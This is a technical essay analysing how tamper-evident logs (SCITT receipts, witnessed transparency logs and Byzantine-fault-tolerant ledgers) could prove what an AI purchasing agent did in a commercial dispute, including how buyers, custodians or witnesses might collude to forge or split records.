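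In the first arrangement, the buyer assigns the numbers. Its software keeps a queue for each agent, signs the records and sends them on, so the agent doesn't have to wait for the custodian. The delay is roughly the time it takes to sign a record, which Sharif put at about 2 milliseconds. A burst of 50 actions would clear in about a tenth of a second.

In the second, the custodian assigns each number when it admits the record, and returns the chain hash that the buyer needs for the next one. Every record then needs a round trip over the network. If that takes 100 milliseconds, the chain can grow by at most ten records a second, and the last of 50 simultaneous actions waits five seconds. A day's 100,000 records would need about 2.8 hours of round trips, so the system keeps up on average, but an outage at the custodian stops the chain. The chain could grow even more slowly if the service delays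 its receipts. According to slides from the July meeting of the SCITT working group, IETF (2026), the standard interface lets a service either return a receipt at once or give the sender an address to check later.

The second method helps the seller, because the buyer can't build a private stretch of chain and revise it before submitting it. But the buyer signs a header that contains the number, so the custodian can't add the number afterwards without breaking the signature. Presumably the buyer would have to learn or predict the number before signing, but Emirdag doesn't explain how.

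With either method, a complete chain covers only one agent ID, and the agent operator assigns the IDs. If the buyer's approval software has a different ID from the purchasing agent, the approval and the order are in separate chains, and only timestamps show which came first. A buyer could also give an agent a second ID for awkward deals, and the first ID's chain would still have no gaps.

### Checking a record

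Emirdag gives verifiers four steps. For entry 6 the seller does the following:

1. Hash the payload and compare the result with the content hash in the header.
2. Recompute the chain hash from the pieces in the header and compare it with the one stated there.
3. Check the buyer's signature.
4. Check that the number is one higher than the previous record's.

A record that passes all four steps counts as "verified", but none of the steps uses the custodian's receipt. So if the buyer rewrites and re-signs the chain from entry 6 onward, it still passes, just as it would in a self-kept log. Step 2 also takes the previous hash from the record itself, so a careful seller should check that hash against entry 5.

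The seller therefore needs a fifth step to check the custodian's signature on the receipt and compare the receipt's chain hash with the record's. Leaving the receipt out of the procedure looks like an oversight, since Emirdag calls it the primary evidence for legal proceedings. But a developer who implements the four steps as written gets almost no benefit from the custodian.

Another weakness of the receipts is that proving an entry is still in the log can take far more data than with a Merkle tree. The chain hash in a receipt ties entry 6 to a position and to everything before it, which Emirdag argues is the same structural guarantee as a Merkle inclusion proof. But to show at the end of the day that entry 6 is still in the log, the custodian has to produce the header of every later record. There could be tens of thousands of these, while a Merkle tree needs 17 hashes. Emirdag plans to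 bring the receipts into line with the standard format in a later version.

### Can anyone still rewrite entry 6?

The buyer can still write and sign a false entry 6, but the custodian has the original. The custodian can't change the approved sum, because it doesn't have the buyer's signing key. It also can't remove only entry 6, because the buyer signed entry 7, which contains entry 6's chain hash. It can still delete entry 6 along with every entry after it.

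| Who cheats | What they can do to the approval | How the seller can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer alone | Present a rewritten entry 6 with a valid signature | Get the original or its receipt from the custodian |
| The custodian alone | Cut the log off after entry 5, or refuse to hand over entry 6 | Produce an earlier receipt for entry 6 or a later entry |
| Both together | Replace or remove entry 6 and issue new receipts | Produce an earlier receipt for entry 6 or a later entry |

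Emirdag admits that an agent operator and a custodian who collude can fabricate, suppress or modify evidence, and that relying parties who have only that custodian's receipts won't detect it. This is a little too pessimistic for a seller who obtained a receipt before the dispute. The seller can show the court that entry 5 has the chain hash 3fa0 in the receipt but d27b in the custodian's current log. The custodian signed both and can't blame the buyer. Birkholz and colleagues point out that nobody can frame a service this way while it controls its keys.

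The custodian normally sends the receipt to whoever submitted the record, in this case the buyer, so the seller should ask for it before shipping the parts. Under SCITT, the buyer can attach the receipt to the signed entry so that the seller can check both at once. If the seller waits until the buyer refuses to pay, it may only be able to get newly issued receipts.

An old receipt isn't perfectly safe either. Birkholz and colleagues allow a service whose signing key was stolen to roll its log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts with a new key. That is sensible after a real theft, but a dishonest custodian could falsely claim that somebody stole the key on the morning of the order, and the seller's receipt would lose most of its value.

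### Does SCITT guarantee a single version?

Emirdag writes that SCITT's non-equivocation property "guarantees" that two relying parties can't see different versions of the same chain. This doesn't fit well with the draft's later trust assumption that the custodian is "operationally honest". An honest custodian wouldn't want to show two versions, so the guarantee adds nothing. If the custodian is dishonest, nothing in the design stops it from showing the seller all eight entries and the court only the first five, and both chains pass all four steps. With the buyer's help, it could also keep two complete chains with different approvals.

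The confusion probably comes from assuming that requiring non-equivocation guarantees it. Birkholz and colleagues require it from any data structure that a SCITT service uses, but a hash chain kept by one company doesn't provide it.

Toraman, of NordenSoft, writes in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (2026) that an issuer can sign two diverging chains, and that detecting this takes a transparency service or an outside witness. The custodian can also sign two diverging chains. One way to detect this is to have witnesses compare the custodian's statements over time.

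Privacy makes it harder to detect a second version of the log for agents than for software suppliers. Birkholz and colleagues define transparency in terms of a publicly available record, and a service with many readers risks being caught if it keeps two versions. Emirdag instead requires custodians to restrict access to the chains, because even the headers reveal how often an agent acts and when. A company has good reason to want this restriction, but it means that perhaps three or four outsiders ever look at the purchasing agent's log, and they may never speak to each other.

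### What independence means when the buyer pays

Emirdag requires the custodian to be a separate party with no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour, and states that the guarantees are void if one entity has both roles. The draft contains no rule about who pays the custodian. If the buyer pays, the custodian has an interest in the buyer renewing its contract, even if it doesn't care whether a particular order was valid. Company auditors have long had the same problem, because the companies they audit pay them.

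A custodian with hundreds of clients has little incentive to forge records over a single order worth 40,000 euros, because it would risk its whole business. The danger is greater when one client provides most of the custodian's income, or when the dispute is large enough to ruin that client. Outright forgery may be less likely than smaller favours, such as answering the seller slowly or accepting the buyer's account of a technical fault. The standard by Birkholz and colleagues does not cover liability or damage to a service's reputation, so the parties have to settle these in their contracts.

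Emirdag has a commercial interest too. The *Evidence Envelope Specification v0.1* (2026) makes the record format free for anyone to use, while VERIDIC's infrastructure for keeping the records stays proprietary. This doesn't make Emirdag's argument for custodians wrong, but outsiders can inspect the format and not the system that is supposed to keep the log append-only, and the seller has to trust that system.

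The seller could reduce the problem by choosing the custodian jointly with the buyer, splitting the fee, and getting a contractual right to fetch receipts directly. Emirdag wants relying parties to be able to verify records without the operator's cooperation, but also wants access to require permission, and doesn't settle who grants it. If the buyer does, the seller still depends on the buyer for access.

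A second custodian would help more. SCITT lets an issuer register the same statement with several services and attach all the receipts. According to the IETF slides, developers registered one statement with two independent services, one based on Microsoft's CCF ledger software and the other a Merkle tree log, and both receipts verified. If the seller picks the second service, the buyer has to corrupt both. This works only if the seller insists on both receipts, since the standard allows a relying party to accept just one. Using two custodians also fits badly with custodian-assigned numbers, because each could assign a different one.

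### Other ways to divide the roles

Other Internet-Drafts for agents divide the work differently. In *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026), the "governance platform" that issues the agents' identities also does the signing and keeps the log, and outsiders may not submit anything. Hood, of the company Nomotic, argues that an agent can't forge its own history because it doesn't have the platform's key. This protects well against a misbehaving agent, but if the buyer runs the platform, the buyer is again keeping its own log.

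Hood acknowledges that a compromised platform could backdate statements, refuse valid ones or show different logs to different people, and leaves the rules for witnesses to a later version. The log's required contents are also much narrower, covering only the creation, suspension, reinstatement, deprecation and revocation of agents. The seller could learn that the purchasing agent existed and was active on the day of the order, but not that anyone approved spending 40,000 euros.

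*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) instead proposes that the user, the agent and the outside service each record their own part. Kühlewind works at Ericsson, and Birkholz, of the research institute Fraunhofer SIT, also co-wrote the SCITT standard. An independent auditing service signs the three parties' records and submits them to a transparency log. For the order, the manager's approval and the agent's purchase would produce separate records, and the seller's system would record the request it received.

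The buyer couldn't quietly change the seller's record, which is an advantage over Emirdag's design, where everything comes from the buyer. But the buyer controls both the manager's software and the agent, so the approval still depends on the buyer. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that collusion is a risk when the same company runs an agent and records its activity. They propose either an independent recorder or registration in a transparency log. Registration stops the buyer from changing the approval later, while an independent recorder could stop the buyer from writing a false one.

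In Toraman's draft, a "receipt" is the issuer's own signed record of an action, and registering it with a transparency service is optional. A buyer could therefore truthfully tell the seller that it has a receipt for the approval when no outsider has ever seen it. Mih (2026), of the company Action State Group, avoids this ambiguity in *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* by labelling each record "self-attested" or "anchored". A verifier may report a record as anchored only after checking a receipt from a transparency service it trusts. The profile also includes a field that may be true only if a human actually made the decision. That is the fact in dispute in entry 6, but the buyer's software fills in the field.

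## How do transparency logs stop a host from showing different records to different people?

A custodian can show the seller a log that contains the manager's approval and show a court another log without it, and both will pass every check. Web engineers have dealt with the same problem since the early 2010s by using transparency logs. A single host keeps the log and publishes its checkpoints, and many outsiders make sure that everyone receives the same ones.

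### Certificates and Go modules

A browser that connects to a bank relies on a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to the bank's web address. Browsers accept certificates from hundreds of authorities, and an intruder who controls any one of them can vouch for a false key for any address. Hackers did this with keys they stole from the authority DigiNotar. Certificate Transparency puts certificates into public logs, so the bank can look for certificates for its address that it didn't request. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling explain in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that browsers should eventually refuse certificates that aren't in a log, which would force the authorities to log every certificate.

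The Go checksum database does something similar for modules, the packages of shared code that users of the Go programming language download. Google logs the name, version and hash of every module version that its download service comes across, and a programmer's computer checks an inclusion proof before accepting a module. To give one programmer a doctored module, Google would have to put its hash in the log, where the author of the real module could find it.

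Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who designs log software, prefers the Go database as a model. One reason he gives in *Building a Transparent Keyserver* is that its users check inclusion proofs, while browsers usually accept a log's signed promise to include a certificate.

### Proving that eight entries extend six

Suppose the buyer keeps its own log again, but now publishes checkpoints. It signs one just after the approval, when the log has six entries, and another after the seller's confirmation, when the log has eight. The seller has both checkpoints and wants to know whether the first six entries have changed.

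The eight-entry root is the hash of h1234 and h5678, and h5678 is the hash of h56 and h78. In the six-entry tree, h56 has no neighbour to pair with, so it moves up a level, and the root is the hash of h1234 and h56. The buyer sends the seller three hashes: h1234, h56 and h78. The seller then does the following:

1. Hash h1234 and h56 together, and compare the result with the six-entry root.
2. Hash h56 and h78 together, which gives h5678.
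3. Hash h1234 and h5678 together, and compare the result with the eight-entry root.

If both comparisons succeed, the larger log begins with the same six entries as the smaller one. The proof is 96 bytes, and the seller doesn't see any of the entries.

Now suppose the buyer changed entry 6 after signing the first checkpoint and built the eight-entry root using x56, the new joint hash of entries 5 and 6. The buyer must send one value for the two entries, and the seller uses it in both comparisons.

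| Value the buyer sends for entries 5 and 6 | Six-entry root | Eight-entry root |
|---|---|---|
| The original, h56 | Matches | Doesn't match |
| The new one, x56 | Doesn't match | Matches |

No other value works for both, unless the buyer can find two inputs with the same hash. The proof fails in the same way if the buyer deletes one of the first six entries or swaps two of them.

### Two logs that both pass

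A consistency proof doesn't stop the buyer from keeping two logs from the start. The logs are identical through entry 5, but entry 6 is the manager's approval in log A and a refusal in log B. The buyer signs checkpoints at six and eight entries for each log, then shows log A to the seller and log B to the court.

The seller gets a valid inclusion proof for the approval, and the court gets one for the refusal. Both also get a valid consistency proof, because each log grew from six entries to eight without changing the first six. The proofs can't expose the buyer, because each one only compares data the buyer gave to the same person.

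If the buyer shows log A to the seller and log B to the court, they can expose this by comparing checkpoints. The two six-entry checkpoints have different roots but both carry the buyer's signature, which proves that the buyer signed two versions of the log. The case is weaker if the seller has only the six-entry checkpoint of log A and the court has only the eight-entry checkpoint of log B. They can ask the buyer for a consistency proof between the two, which the buyer won't be able to produce, but the buyer can blame a broken server.

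### Gossip among verifiers

Verifiers can share the checkpoints they have received with each other, which engineers call gossip. If the host has issued conflicting checkpoints, some verifier will eventually receive both. Anyone can take part, and the host doesn't have to cooperate. Certificate Transparency was meant to rely on gossip.

However, gossip reveals a conflict only after the fact, so a victim may already have accepted a false certificate. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) add in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* that an attacker who controls the victim's internet connection can block gossip altogether. Large projects have also been slow to build gossip protocols. Sigstore, which runs a public log of software signatures, says in its *Frequently asked questions* only that it may develop one if there is demand.

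Gossip suits the purchasing agent's log even less, because so few outsiders ever read it.

### Cosigning by witnesses

Syta and colleagues proposed making the comparison earlier, before the host publishes a checkpoint. The host first sends the checkpoint to a known group of witnesses, who check it and add their signatures, called cosignatures. A verifier accepts the checkpoint only if enough witnesses have signed it, and can check the signatures without contacting anyone.

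The CoSi protocol arranges the witnesses in a tree and combines their cosignatures into a single short one. In tests with up to 8,192 simulated witnesses on 32 machines and a 100-millisecond round-trip delay between machines, a round of signing took less than two seconds on average and never more than three. When the host collected each signature separately, signing became impractical somewhere between 256 and 512 witnesses. Adding CoSi to Google's certificate log software took about 315 lines of code and less than a week of one person's work.

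Cosigning has drawbacks that gossip avoids. The host has to reach the witnesses before it can publish anything, so signing batches makes more sense than signing single entries. The witness group can't be open to everyone, because a dishonest host could fill it with fake witnesses. Syta and colleagues therefore recommend using both methods.

Today's systems use far fewer witnesses than CoSi can handle, and list their signatures one after another. Most follow specifications from C2SP, a community project that publishes cryptographic standards. A public directory, the Witness Network, lists logs whose operators want cosignatures, and participating witnesses add those logs automatically.

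### What a witness stores and checks

The C2SP specification *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* requires a witness to remember very little. For each log, it needs the log's name and public key and the latest checkpoint it cosigned. When the buyer wants a cosignature on its eight-entry checkpoint, the witness does the following:

1. Find the log by its name, and check the buyer's signature on the checkpoint with a key the witness already trusts.
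2. Check that the buyer's proof starts from the size the witness last cosigned, here six entries. If it doesn't, tell the buyer the right size.
3. Check the consistency proof from six entries to eight. If the two sizes are equal, check that the roots are too.
4. Save the new checkpoint.
5. Return a cosignature that includes the current time.

If a proof fails, the witness does not sign, and it may keep the request as possible evidence against the host. The witness must check the proof and save the new checkpoint in a single step. Otherwise, if it handles two requests at once, it could save the older checkpoint last and overwrite its record of the newer one it had signed.

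The witness never sees the entries or the payloads, so it can't tell whether entry 6 is an approval, a refusal or random bytes. It does learn how large the log is and how fast it grows, and a consistency proof can contain the hash of a single entry. For example, if the log grows from five entries to six, the proof includes h6. An outsider could guess the content of a very short entry, such as "approval: yes", and check the guess against the hash, so entries should contain something unpredictable.

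A proof has at most 63 hashes, or about 2 KB, which is enough for any log that could exist in practice, so one small server can witness thousands of logs.

A cosignature means only that nobody has shown that witness a split view, not that none exists, according to a message on the mailing list of Sigsum, another transparency log project. A witness's first cosignature for a log means even less, because the witness has no earlier checkpoint to compare. *Witness* (2025), the documentation for a program that runs witnesses, calls this "trust on first use". So if the buyer could have its log witnessed under a new name whenever it liked, it could start again with a different history each time.

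### How many witnesses have to sign

One honest witness that everyone relies on is enough to rule out a split view. But a single witness may be offline or dishonest, so verifiers usually require cosignatures from a minimum number of witnesses in a larger group.

Suppose verifiers require k of n witnesses, and f witnesses collude with the buyer. To show log A to the seller and log B to the court, the buyer needs k cosignatures on each of two conflicting checkpoints. That makes 2k cosignatures from only n witnesses, so at least 2k − n witnesses have to sign both. An honest witness won't do that, because no consistency proof connects the two checkpoints. All the witnesses who sign both must therefore be colluding, and the buyer fails if it doesn't have enough of them:

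2k − n > f

The rule is exact because, if 2k − n is at most f, the buyer can have its colluders sign both checkpoints and split the honest witnesses between the two.

With a 2-of-3 policy, 2k − n is 1, so f has to be 0, and the policy works only if all three witnesses are honest. If one colludes, the buyer could get log A signed by the colluder and one honest witness, and log B signed by the colluder and the other honest witness. With a 3-of-4 policy, any two groups of three witnesses share at least two members, so one colluder isn't enough to get both logs signed.

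| Policy | Fewest witnesses who sign both logs | Colluders it tolerates | Witnesses who can be offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 of 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 10 | 0 | Unsafe even with none | 7 |

A colluding witness may also refuse to sign, to halt an honest log. To keep running, the log must be able to collect k signatures without the f colluders, so k can't be more than n − f. Both conditions together require at least 3f + 1 witnesses, the number Syta and colleagues cite for protection against Byzantine faults in general. The same number comes up when several companies run a log together.

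Valsorda mentions a policy of 3 of 10, which stays available even if seven witnesses are offline. On its own, it allows a split view without any collusion, because the host can get three cosignatures on log A and three different ones on log B. Valsorda's remedy is to require more from the monitors, who are the people that read the whole log looking for false entries. If ordinary users need k cosignatures and monitors need m, the rule becomes:

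k + m − n > f

With k = 3, n = 10 and no colluders, m must be at least 8, the number Valsorda gives. Tolerating one colluder would take 9, and two would take all 10. The host can collect the extra cosignatures later, so users don't have to wait for them. The C2SP specification doesn't yet define how monitors should get cosignatures that a host fails to provide.

Cosigning assumes that everyone uses the same list of witnesses. If the seller trusts three witnesses and the court trusts three others, the host can show each a different record, cosigned by all three witnesses that party trusts.

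### Old checkpoints

The buyer could instead show the court the log as it stood after entry 5, before the approval. The quorum rule doesn't prevent this, because the witnesses did cosign that checkpoint and it doesn't conflict with the full log, which begins with the same five entries.

The timestamps on the cosignatures solve this. If the court accepts only cosignatures from the last day, the buyer has to get the five-entry checkpoint signed again, and a witness that has already signed an eight-entry checkpoint will refuse. The host then has to get fresh cosignatures even when there are no new entries. Valsorda's system does this once a day, but its first version didn't check how old the cosignatures were when someone monitored the log, which took about 15 lines of code to fix.

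### Valsorda's keyserver

In December 2025 Valsorda published a complete example, a server where people look up each other's encryption keys by email address. A dishonest server could hand out a false key and read the messages encrypted with it. Valsorda put the keys in a transparency log, so the owner of an address can see every key the server has given out for it.

The change added 472 lines of code, 43 of them for the witnesses. The rest builds the log and the monitoring tool and hides the email addresses. When someone registers a key, the server waits for cosignatures from two of three witnesses before it answers, which adds less than a second. People who look up a key receive a finished proof that their software checks without contacting the log or the witnesses.

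The choice of witnesses is less convincing. They belong to Google's TrustFabric team, the VPN company Mullvad, and Geomys, which is Valsorda's organisation and also runs the keyserver. A 2-of-3 policy fails if even one witness colludes with the log's operator. If Geomys turned dishonest, its witness could cosign two versions of the log, with TrustFabric's signature on one and Mullvad's on the other. The policy therefore protects users from a thief who steals only the keyserver's signing key, but not from the keyserver's operator.

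Showing monitors all three cosignatures would fix this, since 2 + 3 − 3 = 2 > 1, but monitoring would then stop whenever any witness was offline. The original choice is reasonable enough for a demonstration, but a buyer who copied it for a purchasing log would have to replace the Geomys witness with one that neither the buyer nor its suppliers control.

### What it costs to run

Figures from working logs are encouraging. *Maintenance on IPng's Halloumi and Lipase logs* (van Pelt, 2025) describes a certificate log with 4,765,491 entries, about as many as the purchasing agent produces in 48 days. A clean-up reduced the log from 146 gigabytes of disk space to 5.3, and checking the whole log afterwards took 62 seconds.

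Sigstore's Rekor, which logs software signatures, is the best-known transparency log outside of certificates. Sigstore says the public version has an on-call team and aims for 99.5% availability, which allows about 44 hours of downtime a year. A redesigned version, which Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* describes as cheaper to run, is in production. Sigstore says the older version remains the default because the new one would break existing software.

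Witnesses cost even less to run. IPng Networks, a network operator, tested a witness at 600 requests a second and with 50,000 logs, according to its *Certificate Transparency* page. At one cosignature a minute per log, 600 requests a second would be enough for 36,000 logs. Valsorda writes that witnesses are cheap enough for operators to run as a free public service.

Valsorda registered the keyserver for 1,440 requests a day, or one a minute. At that rate, the purchasing agent's log would gain about 69 entries between checkpoints, and the exposure window would be roughly a minute plus the time to collect the cosignatures. The host's computing load would hardly change. The round trip to the witnesses is the slow part, but the agent has to wait for it only if the company wants the approval witnessed before the order goes out.

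### How many independent witnesses are there?

The supply of witnesses is a bigger problem than their cost. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that 15 custodians look after ArmoredWitness devices, which are small computers used only for witnessing. However, TrustFabric operates the network, and the article counts the whole network as one "reputational unit".

For the quorum rule, counting all 15 as one witness is safest. This may be slightly unfair to TrustFabric, because a public log records updates to the devices' software, so a malicious update would leave traces. But the seller would have to rely on somebody to check that log.

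Most other public witnesses are still being tested. TrustFabric's other witnesses include a development witness, which transparency.dev tells people not to rely on for any reason, and a staging witness, used for final testing before full service. Valsorda's keyserver uses the development witness. TrustFabric is still preparing a production witness. IPng has testing and staging witnesses but no launch date for its production witness. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns of "decent odds of encountering bugs".

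A company could get cosignatures from several organisations today, but a rule requiring cosignatures from 3 of 4 witnesses would need four independent organisations that promise a reliable service, and those would be hard to find. The company could recruit its own witnesses, such as the seller's bank, an industry association and two audit firms. The software is free, and confidentiality isn't a major obstacle because witnesses don't see any prices.

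### What the host still controls

Witnesses fix the history that the host has published, but the host still decides what goes into it. If the manager approves at 14:02:10 and the agent orders at 14:02:40, the buyer can swap the two entries before the next checkpoint. After that, the order is fixed, even if it is wrong. The witnesses' timestamps also limit backdating, as does a root that the seller received on Monday evening.

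The host can also refuse an entry, and the witnesses won't notice. 1F916 Protocol Project's *The Agent Record* (2026), a proposal for witnessed agent logs, proposes that hosts return a signed receipt as soon as they accept an entry. If the entry doesn't appear under a later checkpoint, the sender can publish the receipt as evidence. This catches a host that accepts an entry and then drops it, but doesn't help against a host that never answers. According to the draft, nobody can prevent such refusals.

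Finally, only the host has the data, so if it loses an entry, the witnesses can't restore it from their checkpoints. No one else can tell whether the host lost the entry by accident or is hiding it. Valsorda's keyserver, for example, stores the keys separately from the log, and Valsorda warns that losing a key would look exactly like hiding a false one.

### Who would monitor a private log?

Valsorda calls transparency logs "useless without monitoring". Witnesses make sure that the bank sees the same certificate log as everyone else, but a false certificate can go unnoticed if the bank never checks the log. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes work on a program that monitors the public log Rekor and alerts software maintainers when somebody signs a release in their name. A monitor normally has to download the entire log, but Valsorda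 expected a design that avoids this, called Verifiable Indexes, to be ready by the end of 2026.

A useful monitor needs access to the log and must know what the log should contain. The bank knows which certificates it requested, but it is harder to find someone who knows what the purchasing agent's log should contain.

The purchasing manager probably comes closest, because she would notice an approval she never gave, but she works for the buyer. The seller knows only about its own order, and the buyer won't let it read about other suppliers. An outside auditor under a confidentiality agreement could read everything and run automatic checks, such as whether every order above the limit follows an approval for the same sum, but couldn't tell whether an approval was genuine. Checking the integrity of a day's 100,000 entries would take less than two seconds at the speed van Pelt measured.

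*Notarized Agents* relies on the agent's owner to monitor the log. In its design, every service the agent calls signs an encrypted receipt and publishes it in a witnessed log, and only the owner can read the contents. This makes sense when one company owns an agent and another runs it. In the disputed order, the buyer both owns and runs the agent, so the seller would gain nothing from the buyer's monitoring.

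I would still expect an unmonitored log to be worth more in a commercial dispute than in web security.

The victim of a false certificate usually doesn't know anything is wrong, so someone else has to monitor the log. But the seller knows which order is in dispute and when it took place. If witnesses cosigned the log that week, the seller can ask for entry 6 and its proof months later, and the buyer can't have changed the entry in the meantime.

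### Witnessed logs for agents

At least two Internet-Drafts from August 2026 apply witnesses to agent logs. Both are early work by small groups.

The Agent Record gives every agent its own log at a shared registry, which signs a checkpoint every five minutes. That leaves about as many entries open to rewriting as Emirdag's 300-second limit. Witnesses check each checkpoint and publish their cosignatures where the registry can't alter them. Software that checks a record has to return one of four verdicts:

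| Verdict | What the verifier knows |
|---|---|
| Witnessed | All proofs pass, and a witness the verifier chose confirms that the log extends an earlier version |
| Consistent-unwitnessed | All proofs pass with a registry key the verifier already had, but no chosen witness has signed |
| Unanchored | All proofs pass, but every key came with the record itself |
| Diverged | A proof or key check failed, or a witness refused to sign |

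The "unanchored" verdict is a good idea because a forger can easily make a new key, sign a false record with it and supply both together. The project learned this when two outside reviewers each found a case where its software trusted a key from the record it was checking. The project later found that its software also accepted forged proofs if the stated log size was more than about 4.3 billion entries. A forger could state that size without writing the entries, which would take the purchasing agent over a century.

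The label "witnessed" requires only one cosignature, so it is a weaker guarantee than it seems. If the seller chooses one witness and the court another, the registry can show each witness a different log without any collusion. To catch this, the seller and the court would have to choose the same witness or compare what they saw. The project reports that its registry serves more than 600 agents, but nobody outside the project has yet built a verifier from the draft alone.

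The other draft, *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), suits the buyer better because it keeps the log on the buyer's own server and sends only checkpoints outside the company. The buyer announces the longest interval it will allow between checkpoints, so a missing one is a warning. The buyer also has to name its witnesses, and it may not count one that it runs itself, which Mih calls "a replica". By that standard, the keyserver has two witnesses.

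Mih also distinguishes witnesses from services that only register a checkpoint. A SCITT custodian that treats checkpoints like any other signed statement would accept checkpoints from both log A and log B and issue a valid receipt for each. The receipts would prove when the checkpoints existed, but not that one log extends the other. A seller who receives such a receipt should ask whether the custodian compared the checkpoint with the previous one.

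The draft recommends that verifiers consult several witnesses if they fear collusion, but it doesn't set a quorum. Mih also concedes that a witnessed log may not be the company's only log. The buyer could keep a second log under another name, with equally good cosignatures, and choose which one to produce after the price collapses. The seller can prevent this by having the contract name the log and its witnesses before the first order.

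## What is gained, and what does it cost, when several operators must agree on every entry?

Witnesses can stop the buyer from rewriting published entries, but the buyer still decides what goes into the log and in what order, and it has the only copy. Suppose the buyer, the seller, an auditor and an insurer each run a server with its own copy of the log, and an entry counts only when enough of the four servers agree on it. The buyer then can't change entry 6 alone, and the seller can add entries without the buyer's permission. But four organisations have to keep servers running, and every entry takes several rounds of messages between the servers. Engineers call this a permissioned ledger, because the group decides who may join.

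### Crashes and lies

Many companies keep several copies of their data in case a machine breaks. Raft, which Ongaro and Ousterhout (2014) introduced in *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm*, is a common way to keep the copies identical. One server acts as leader. It numbers each new entry and sends it to the others, and the entry counts once a majority of the servers have stored it. A group of five servers can keep working after two of them fail.

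Ongaro and Ousterhout assume that servers fail only by stopping, so the other servers accept what the leader sends. If a server's entry 6 conflicts with the one a newer leader sends, the server deletes its own entry 6 and everything after it. This works well for repairing a server that was offline. But if the buyer's server is the leader and the buyer has tampered with its software, the buyer can use the same rule to replace the approval on all four machines.

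The four companies therefore need a protocol that tolerates Byzantine faults, in which a server may send false messages. Such protocols have existed for decades, but business software was slow to adopt them. Hyperledger Fabric, a widely used open-source permissioned ledger, could tolerate only crashes until version 3.0, according to LF Decentralized Trust's *Hyperledger Fabric v3*.

### How four servers agree on entry 6

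Most of these protocols descend from PBFT, which Castro and Liskov (1999) published in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*. They built a file server on it that ran only 3% slower than an ordinary one. With four servers, PBFT tolerates one liar. If the buyer's server is the leader, entry 6 goes through these steps:

1. **Request.** The buyer's approval software sends the signed approval to the leader.
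2. **Proposal.** The leader gives the approval the number 6 and sends the number and the approval's hash to the other three servers.
3. **Prepare.** Each of the three checks the signatures, and checks that it hasn't already accepted something else as number 6 from this leader. It then tells all the others that it accepts.
4. **Commit.** Once a server has the proposal and matching acceptances from two of the three non-leaders (its own counts), it tells everyone that it is ready to commit.
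5. **Reply.** Once a server has three matching commit messages, including its own, it adds the entry to its log and confirms this to the sender. The sender waits for two matching confirmations, because one could be a lie.

The prepare round stops two different entries from becoming number 6 under the same leader, because an honest server would have to accept both, and honest servers accept only one.

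The commit round protects the decision if the leader fails. When an entry commits, at least two honest servers have proof that three servers accepted it. A new leader must collect reports from three of the four servers, and any three include at least one of those two. The new leader therefore receives the proof and must keep the approval as number 6.

So that the leader can be replaced, every other server starts a timer when it receives a valid entry. If the timer runs out before the entry is in the log, the server stops accepting proposals and calls for the next server in a fixed order to take over. With that request, it sends its proof of every recent entry that reached the commit round. The new leader proposes those entries again under their old numbers and fills any gaps with blanks. A single server can't replace the leader. The waiting time doubles after each failed attempt, so a slow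 network doesn't cause endless changes of leader.

A dishonest leader could propose a false timestamp along with an entry. Castro and Liskov suggest that the leader collect signed values from three servers and that everyone use the median. If one of the three values is false, the median still matches one of the other two or falls between them, so the buyer can't backdate an approval on its own.

### Why three servers are not enough

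If two of three servers are enough to accept an entry, one dishonest server can get two versions of it accepted, as with a 2-of-3 witness policy. Requiring all three to accept every entry lets one broken server stop the log.

Castro and Liskov give the general argument. Let n be the number of servers and f the number that may be faulty. The log has to make progress after n − f servers have answered, since the other f may never answer. But the silent servers may be honest and merely slow, in which case f of the answers could be lies. That leaves n − 2f honest answers, and they must outnumber the lies:

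n − 2f > f, so n must be at least 3f + 1

This is the same minimum as for witnesses, and it comes from the same kind of overlap between groups. Raft needs only 2f + 1 servers because it assumes that faulty servers crash rather than send false messages.

| Faulty servers | Needed if servers only crash | Needed if servers may lie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 |

Adding a bank as a fifth member would not let the group tolerate a second liar, and it would require more messages. Some newer designs use extra servers to commit entries faster. *BlueBottle* (2025) describes one that needs 5f + 1 servers to tolerate f liars, or six servers to tolerate one.

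### Does HotStuff help a small group?

In PBFT, every server sends messages to every other server. Agreeing on one entry takes 2n(n − 1) messages among n servers, which is 24 for four servers and 19,800 for a hundred.

HotStuff, by Yin, Malkhi and colleagues (2018), reduces the number of messages by having servers send their votes to the leader, which combines them into one short signature and sends it back out. It uses three rounds of voting instead of two, and then the leader announces the result. This takes about 7(n − 1) messages for n servers, or 21 for four servers and 693 for a hundred.

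Yin and colleagues count signatures and authentication codes, because checking those takes the most computing. In a ledger with n members, the number needed for a normal decision grows with n² in PBFT and with n in HotStuff. When a leader fails, it grows with n³ in PBFT but still with n in HotStuff. This difference matters a great deal for a ledger with hundreds of members. The buyer's group has little reason to prefer HotStuff, which would save it three messages per entry but add a round of voting.

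### What dishonest members can do to entry 6

| Who cheats | What they can do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer | Submit a false approval, or delay a real one while its server leads | Change or delete entry 6 in the other copies |
| The buyer and the insurer | Stop the log, or get the seller and the auditor to commit different versions | Replace entry 6 once the seller and the auditor have both committed it |
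| The buyer, the insurer and the auditor | Sign a completely new log | Take back the signed version the seller already has |

The buyer gains little by cheating alone. If it tells a court that entry 6 was a refusal, the other three members can contradict it. It can still record a false approval in the first place, because they can check the signature but not what the manager decided.

Two cheating servers can do much more than one. Since every entry needs votes from three servers, the buyer and the insurer can halt the log by withholding theirs. If one of them leads, they can also propose an approval to the seller and a refusal to the auditor and vote for both, so each honest server sees three matching votes for a different entry. The seller and the auditor will discover this when they compare messages, and if the votes are signed, they can prove who cheated.

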